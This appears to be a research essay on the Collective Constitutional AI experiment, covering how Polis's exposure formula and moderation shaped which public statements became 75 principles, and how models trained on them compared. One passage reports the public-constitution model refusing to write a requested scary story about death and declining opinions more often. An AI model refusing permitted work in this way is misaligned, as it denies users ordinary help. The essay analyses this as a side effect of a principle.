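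| 50 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The priority of the well-liked statement rises at first because Polis starts with a high estimate of the share of people who will pass, one half. After 50 votes, the priority has settled at about an eighth of its starting value.

Suppose a new statement joins 274 established ones that each have a priority of 0.6. The new statement has a 3% chance of being shown next, compared with 0.35% for each of the others. If 80% of people agree with it, it will collect 20 votes from roughly the next 40 participants, assuming they take part one after another and each vote on 38 statements.

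The formula contains a mild feedback loop, since agreement raises a statement's priority. Once the newness factor has worn off, Polis shows the statement with 80% agreement about four times as often as the one with 40%, though an extremity of 1 for the less popular statement would cancel this difference. The extra views bring both agree and disagree votes, so they don't push up the share of people who agree, which is the share used later. Any statement the moderators accept can still appear to any participant at any time, according to *Semi Randomly*, part of the Computational Democracy Project's Polis documentation.

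A list sorted by votes would have spread the votes much less evenly. If everyone had voted on only the top 40 of 275 statements, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.85. Under the Polis formula, if half of the statements had 80% agreement, the other half had 40%, and all had the same extremity, the half with more agreement would get at most about four fifths of the votes, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.3. Random promotion in a ranked list also gives unseen items a chance to be seen, but leaves most of the list in order of popularity.

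Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements still collect more votes, because people who have already left never see the later ones.

Huang and colleagues modified Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants could finish after 40 votes. The researchers don't name the version of Polis or describe any change to the priority formula. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the project, mentions that some people may have missed similar statements because of how Polis routes them. This suggests that Polis used its usual weighting, but doesn't confirm the exact formula.

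Polis votes held today may work differently. In July 2025, Colin Megill, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, submitted code to fix a bug that had set every priority to zero in a newer part of the software. He also suggested that future versions might show a mix of statements on topics a person cares about, statements that matter to everyone, and weighted random ones. In a 2026 plan, the Polis developers wrote that their new Python code did not yet calculate priorities. When priorities are missing, the server gives every statement the same chance of being shown.

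### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The moderators probably affected exposure more than the formula did. The Collective Intelligence Project removed 852 statements, about three quarters of the total, because they were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. The 275 remaining statements could each get up to 139 votes on average, compared with 34 if votes had been split evenly among all 1,127. Removing statements reduced the number of votes needed to try every item, but a good idea that the moderators misjudged could win no more votes.

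To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a Polis measure called group-aware consensus. Polis places people with similar votes close together on a map, then divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two, with 708 and 386 people. (The total is more than 1,002 because these figures include participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid.) A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

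$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

Suppose 98% of group A and 65% of group B agree with a statement. Overall agreement is 86.4%, but the score is only 0.64. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with has slightly less overall support but a higher score, 0.74.

The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have passed. The researchers arrived at this number by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the new constitution to resemble one they knew they could train on.

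The median score was 0.70, so many statements scored close to the cut-off. If a statement has 139 votes, split between the groups in proportion to their size, and 85% of each group agrees, its score has a standard error of about 0.05. So another sample of Americans would probably have selected a somewhat different set of statements.

Exposure can also affect whether a statement passes, because Polis adds one imaginary agree vote and one imaginary non-agree vote to each group. If 9 out of 10 voters in each group agree with a statement, its score is 0.69 and it fails. If 18 out of 20 agree, the score is 0.75 and it passes. A late statement with few votes could therefore fail while an equally popular early one passes, assuming the researchers used this standard estimate.

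The researchers wrote the first 21 statements to show participants what a suitable rule looks like. They thought it unlikely that these "seed statements" made a material difference, and the final constitution partly supports this. At least nine of the 21 (about 43%) appear in it, alone or merged with others, which is similar to the share of all statements that passed the cut-off (just under half). But five of those nine were based on Anthropic's own constitution, so some of the overlap between the two constitutions comes from the researchers. The seed statements may also have influenced what participants wrote.

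*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates partly answers this objection, because a smaller group can block a statement that the larger one likes. But it only protects people whose votes form a group that Polis detects. A statement still passes if 14% of each group strongly objects to it and everyone else agrees.

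The researchers then merged similar statements by hand. For example, they combined ten statements about objectivity into four principles. Anthropic explains that some participants may have repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier version, so keeping every copy would have given that idea extra weight for an arbitrary reason. But keeping the copies might have preserved majority opinion better, and Anthropic was not sure it had made the right choice.

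Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and about half of the concepts overlapped. The public version emphasizes objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's does. A principle that barely made the cut-off counted as much as one that nearly everybody supported.

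### Two models, two constitutions

In Constitutional AI, a model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices form preference pairs used to train a reward model. The public therefore voted on the principles, and an AI model applied them to individual responses.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, which they call the standard constitution. Both models were the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. Only the constitution differed between the two training runs, which used the same prompts, other training data, settings and random seed. Anthropic calls using the same prompts "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of them. The comparison could therefore understate the effect of those principles.

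Capability barely changed:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores come from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better response. The 22-point gap means the standard model would win about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues describe it as only just statistically significant. They call the measure "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the table of results, so it isn't certain which model did better.

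The clearest difference was in social bias. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. The principle about accessibility may explain the large improvement on disability. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the improvement may not be reliable.

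The researchers compared the models' answers to survey questions about political opinions with those of various groups of Americans. Both models were somewhat closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the balance between groups was about the same in each. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of its principles about impartiality. A model trained on principles chosen by the public can therefore give answers that are less like the public's.

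The two models differ more in individual responses. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, but the standard model wrote one. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", which probably seemed harmless to people voting on it in the abstract. Showing participants sample responses, which Huang and colleagues suggest for future work, might have revealed the problem. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

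The researchers also did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

### Testing the effect of the exposure rule

Neither model was trained on principles from a popularity-ranked vote, so the effect of Polis's exposure rule on the model is unknown. The two constitutions also differed in authorship, length and wording, and any of these differences could have reduced the bias.

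Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes and their code. The paper doesn't list vote counts per statement, but a reader should be able to count them from the released data and calculate a Gini coefficient. A researcher could also use the data for a first test of the exposure rule, without training a model. They could estimate how many votes each statement would have received in a list sorted by popularity, keep a random sample of that size from its real votes, and repeat the selection of principles. If nearly the same principles passed, the exposure rule would probably matter little for this dataset. If many changed, it would be worth training a second model on the new set. The test would not account for the possibility that participants who had seen different statements might also have proposed different ones.

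The Collective Intelligence Project has also published *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)*, a platform on which communities can write constitutions from their own poll results and use them to create models. The platform could make the full experiment easier to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to several separate communities, as in the Music Lab experiment, and use weighted random order in half of them and a list sorted by votes in the rest. They could then train a model on each community's principles.
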